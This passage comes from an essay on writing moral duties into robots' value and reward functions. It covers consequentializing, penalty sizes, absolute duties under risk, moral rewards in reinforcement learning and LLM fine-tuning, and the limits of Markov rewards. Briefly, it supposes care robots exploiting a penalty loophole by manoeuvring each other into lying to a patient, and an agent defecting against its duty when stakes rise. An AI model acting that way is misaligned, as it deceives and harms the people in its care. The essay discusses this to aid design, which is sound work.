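The first function is what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights". A function that forbids the killing in both versions must use values that depend on the agent and the time. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. A. Schroeder (2017) describes an absolute ban on lying in these terms, with each agent giving infinite disvalue to her own lies. Portmore's entry defends the dependence on the agent by arguing that people have a special responsibility for their own promises.

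Brown doubts that this still amounts to maximising *the* good, and concludes that agent-relative theories give each person a different thing to maximise. He proved that a ranking of this kind is never unique. Such a ranking compares how good one outcome is relative to one person with how good another outcome is relative to someone else. These comparisons make no difference to what either person should do, so one could change them all and get a different ranking with the same verdicts. Brown's proof therefore counts against the reply that everyone maximises the same good in the way that all the runners in a race pursue winning, although each achieves it differently.

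Oddie and Milne (1991) argued in *Act and value* that values shared by everyone can represent a very wide range of moral theories. This depends largely on which choices the values have to cover. Brown tests a theory by asking what two people should each do when choosing between the same two possible worlds. He concedes that if only realistic choices count, two people may never face the same pair of worlds, and then agent-relative theories could pass his test. The shared values would have to reflect who had the choice as well as who did the killing.

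Engineers can ignore much of this dispute because they can give each robot its own function. But if two care robots each lose points only for their own lies, neither loses any for manoeuvring the other into lying to Mr Smith. The designer would have to add a penalty for that too.

A function can also account for motives, for example by subtracting 10 points only for lies told to sell an exercise bike, but the program still has to identify the robot's aim first.

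### Theories that resist

Brown defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and that an act is right when no available act leads to a higher-ranked world. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it gives all agents the same verdict on the same options, always leaves at least one option permissible, and satisfies a condition he calls dominance.

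The second condition excludes genuine dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. If the robot loses 10 points whether it breaks its promise to Mr Smith or its promise to his daughter, the two options tie for first place and both are permissible. If the penalties differ, only the option with the smaller penalty is permissible. No choice of penalties makes both options wrong, because at least one of a finite set of options must have the highest score.

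Brown argues that an option is one of the best if no other option is better, so a consequentialist has to permit it. This applies even when two options are neither equal nor ranked, which one might otherwise take to mean that neither is best. Brown's example is a host who promises to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain. A host who chooses Salisbury Cathedral has kept the promise if no sight is more impressive, even if nobody can rank the cathedral against Stonehenge.

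Under dominance, if one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the second can never be right when the first is available. Duties of rescue can violate this. Suppose a burning building is so dangerous that nobody is required to enter, but anyone who does could carry out two children as easily as one. Many people would say that it is permissible to stay outside or save both children, but wrong to save only one. If only one child is inside, however, either staying outside or saving that child is permissible. To match these verdicts, a programmer must score staying outside higher than saving one child in the first case and the same in the second. The scores could depend on which other options are available, but the programmer would need to know the verdicts before choosing them.

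Portmore's entry describes a way to permit both self-sacrifice and self-interest by using two rankings. One counts only the good of others, while the other counts everyone's good but gives the agent's own ten times the weight. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. Portmore admits that the multiplier seems arbitrary, and the method gives up having a single value to maximise, which made rewriting duties as values attractive.

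Brown thinks such limits count in favour of consequentialism, since a theory that could imitate every other would have no content. They are less welcome to a designer, because a robot meant to recognise dilemmas, or acts beyond the call of duty, needs more information than which act scores highest.

### How large a penalty?

Even when a function can give the right verdicts, someone has to choose its penalties. If killing subtracts 1,000 points and each life saved adds 1, the function permits a killing that saves 1,001 people, which may suit a threshold deontologist. But if curing a headache adds 0.001 points, the function also permits a killing that cures 1,000,001 headaches. The penalty also determines how much risk counts, since a 1% chance of killing subtracts 10 points.

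The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a cleverer way to make a finite penalty absolute. The designer puts an upper limit on the value of the benefits and sets the penalty above it. For example, saving *n* lives could be worth

100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ),

which never reaches 100, while killing costs 1,000. No number of lives can then justify a certain killing, but enough lives can justify a risk of just under 10%.

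The drawback is that later lives count for less. The first life adds 1 point and the five-hundredth adds less than 0.007, although the five-hundredth person has as much to lose as the first. The function is also extremely risk-averse. It ranks saving 500 people for certain (99.3 points) above a 99% chance of saving a million (99.0).

An infinite penalty does not change the value of the benefits, but it causes problems when outcomes are uncertain because it stays infinite when multiplied by any nonzero probability. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith imagines a patient who will die without treatment and three medicines that would cure him, each with some risk of a fatal reaction.

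| Option | Risk of death | Score with an infinite penalty | Two-part score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First medicine | 20% | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| Second medicine | 1% | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
| Third medicine | 1 in 100 million | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) |
| No treatment | certain | −∞ | (−1, 0) |

Any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite, so all four options tie and a maximiser may choose any of them. The doctor should obviously give the third medicine, and the program chooses it when it uses the two-part score in the last column. The first number in that score covers deaths, and the second covers lesser harms such as headaches. The program compares the second numbers only when the first numbers are equal.

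This ranks the medicines correctly but is still far too strict. Driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend carries a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian, say 1 in 100 million. The drive scores (−0.00000001, 0), and staying at home while the friend has a headache scores (0, −1). Staying at home has the higher first number, so nobody may drive, even to cure a million headaches. Two real options almost never carry exactly the same risk of death, so the second number would hardly ever affect the decision.

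Martin Smith's remedy, which builds on work by Chad Lee-Stronach, lets the agent ignore risks below some threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 50 million, the drive scores (0, 0) and becomes permissible. But suppose the friend takes a painkiller from a pile of 100 million pills, one of which is poisoned. If the program lists the possible outcomes as "poison" and "painkiller", it ignores the poison. If it lists them pill by pill, every outcome falls below the threshold, so it ignores them all and has nothing to compare. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects to ignoring any risk because the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Smith proposes ignoring risks for being abnormal instead of improbable. Taking the poisoned pill would be no more abnormal than taking any other, so presumably the agent could not ignore it.

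*Bounded Morality* applies its infinite penalty for rule-breaking to whole plans. Each plan's outcome is known in advance, so the penalty is never multiplied by a probability. The paper avoids the problem of the three medicines only by leaving out the uncertainty that causes it.

Because the barrier requires the rules to hold at every step, looking further ahead can only reduce the number of acceptable plans. A robot that has made incompatible promises about Mr Smith's falls finds many acceptable plans if it looks ahead only to breakfast, but none if it looks ahead to a fall that is sure to happen. Every plan then scores minus infinity, so a program that simply picks a highest-scoring plan could pick any of them.

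*Bounded Morality* also measures each strategy by its "regret", the welfare it loses compared with an ideal agent that has unlimited time to think. If welfare is just the number of deaths avoided, a surgeon who refuses to kill one patient to save five has a regret of four lives. This measure treats the prohibition as a shortcut that gave the wrong answer, whereas a deontologist thinks the surgeon was right to refuse.

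### Absolute duties under risk

Jackson and Smith (2006) argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that absolute duties cannot handle risk. In their best-known case, two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people. You can stop a skier only by shooting him. Your moral theory requires you to shoot deliberate killers and absolutely forbids shooting innocent people, but you don't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

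Suppose the theory permits a shot when the chance that the target is innocent is below 10%, and that each of the two skiers independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92² = 0.1536, or about 15%, so shooting both is forbidden. Applying the limit to each shot separately would make it wrong to kill both skiers with one bullet but permissible to kill them with two.

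Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out the alternatives. If any risk of a breach makes an act wrong, nearly everything is wrong, since almost any act might break some promise the agent has forgotten. If only certainty counts, the duty almost never applies. A threshold between the two leads to the skiers' paradox, which also arises in criminal trials. Suppose courts may convict when the chance of innocence is below 1%, and they convict 1,000 people who each have a 0.5% chance of being innocent. Each conviction is acceptable, but there is a 99% chance that at least one person convicted is innocent.

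A finite penalty avoids the paradox. Suppose each life saved adds 1 point and shooting an innocent skier subtracts 100. If shooting a skier saves 10 people and the skier has an 8% chance of being innocent, the expected value is 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 2 points. Shooting two such skiers is worth 4 points, regardless of how many bullets are used. But the duty is no longer absolute, since the same function permits shooting a skier who is certainly innocent if doing so saves 101 people.

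In a reply discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch keep the threshold but apply it to each potential victim separately. Neither skier faces more than an 8% risk of being wronged, so both shots are permissible. Critics point out that the paradox returns when several acts endanger the same person. Huemer adds that this rule permits exposing many people to risks just below the threshold but forbids exposing one person to a risk just above it. With a 10% threshold, an agent could impose a 9% risk of death on each of 1,000 people, about 90 of whom would die, but not an 11% risk on one.

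Another reply relies on double effect. If the absolute duty forbids only *intending* harm to the innocent, an agent who knows its own intentions can be certain of obeying it. Huemer doubts that people know their intentions so well. A robot with its goal stored in its software might know them better, but this doesn't help with the skiers, because the shooter intends to kill them and is uncertain only about whether they are innocent.

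Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects the assumption that a deontologist should multiply anything by a probability. He describes a truck driver who could take a short cut across farmland where children often play, but who would not see them. Tenenbaum holds that driving there is wrong even if the truck carries food to a famine, but that it may be required in the harvest season, when the children have to stay away. He thinks the risk matters because it changes which act the driver is performing. Duties govern intentional acts, and driving over a field where children play is a different act from driving over one that is almost certainly empty.

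This is more faithful to deontology than a penalty multiplied by a probability. It also explains how a reckless driver can wrong the children even if he happens to miss them all, which is hard to express if the value of an outcome cannot depend on how likely the alternatives were. But a programmer would still have to specify when a field is empty enough for crossing it to count as a different act, which may reintroduce a threshold.

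### Rewards that teach a duty

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi wrote a duty into the reward function of reinforcement learning agents in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their agents repeatedly play two-player games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The deontological agent receives a penalty if it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and zero otherwise. The utilitarian agent's reward is the two players' combined payoff.

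To compare them, suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Let the penalty be 5, and let the partner repeat its last move.

| Partner | Agent | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | cooperates | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperates | defects | 4 | −5 |
| Defects | cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| Defects | defects | 2 | 0 |

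Both rewards favour cooperating with a cooperator. After the other agent defects, the utilitarian reward still favours cooperation, even though the defector then takes all the points, while the deontological reward is the same for either action. The duty is therefore conditional, which a single value for "defect" could not express. It is also easy to satisfy unhelpfully, since two agents who have started defecting against each other can continue forever without a penalty.

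In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), the same researchers used these rewards to fine-tune a language model. Agents trained on either reward mostly learned to cooperate with a cooperative partner. Moral rewards could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the strategies it learned carried over to other games.

A designer who also wants the agent to win points could add the game's payoffs to the deontological reward. Against a partner who always cooperates, defecting earns 1 extra point but incurs a penalty of 5, so the agent cooperates. If the stakes are ten times higher and the penalty stays the same, defecting earns 10 extra points, so the agent defects despite the duty. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) encountered a more general form of this problem when they trained agents to act under uncertainty between moral theories.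 The uncertainty could curb the extreme behaviour that comes from following one theory, but it was hard to find a principled trade-off between reward functions with no common scale.

### Duties that no ordinary reward expresses

An ordinary, or "Markov", reward depends only on the current situation and what the agent does in it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues proved that no such reward can capture certain tasks, including some that divide an agent's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

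Separate rewards for each act cannot always represent a duty to treat people alike. Suppose a robot visits Mr Smith in the morning and his neighbour in the afternoon. It may be strict or lenient about biscuits, but it must treat both men the same way. Let *s*₁ and *l*₁ be the rewards for being strict and lenient in the morning, and *s*₂ and *l*₂ the rewards in the afternoon. The two fair policies earn *s*₁ + *s*₂ and *l*₁ + *l*₂, and the two unfair ones earn *s*₁ + *l*₂ and *l*₁ + *s*₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the fair policies cannot both earn more than the unfair ones.

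The designer can solve this by including the robot's morning decision in its description of the afternoon and penalising any departure from that decision. Many duties that depend on past events need the same treatment. For example, the designer can reward the robot for repaying a loan or apologising for a lie only if the description includes a record of the loan or the lie. Abel and colleagues also provide a fast method for finding a suitable reward in a given environment or showing that none exists.

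Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) also found, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, that, roughly, a single reward can capture several objectives only if the agent should maximise a weighted sum of them. A duty to put the worst-off person first doesn't have that form. Suppose three policies give Mr Smith and his neighbour benefits of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The duty requires the third. But if Mr Smith's benefit has weight *w* and his neighbour's has weight 1 − *w*, the first two policies score 10*w* and 10(1 − *w*), so one of them always scores at least 5, while the third scores 4.

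No fixed weighted sum can give a duty strict priority over a job in every environment. In one finite environment, a large enough penalty for breaking the duty can give the same best policy as strict priority, but another environment may require a larger penalty. Skalse and Abate also showed that ordinary rewards cannot express most kinds of risk aversion, such as preferring a safe course to a gamble with the same average result.

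Their "modal" tasks concern what could happen as well as what does. The robot's promise that Mr Smith can always get out of the house is one such duty, because locking him in breaks it even if he sleeps through the night and never tries a door. In a house with two doors, a designer can penalise the robot for locking the second. If the robot moves with him to a house with three doors, the same penalty applies even though locking a second door still leaves him a way out. If the new house has only one door, the robot can lock him in without penalty.
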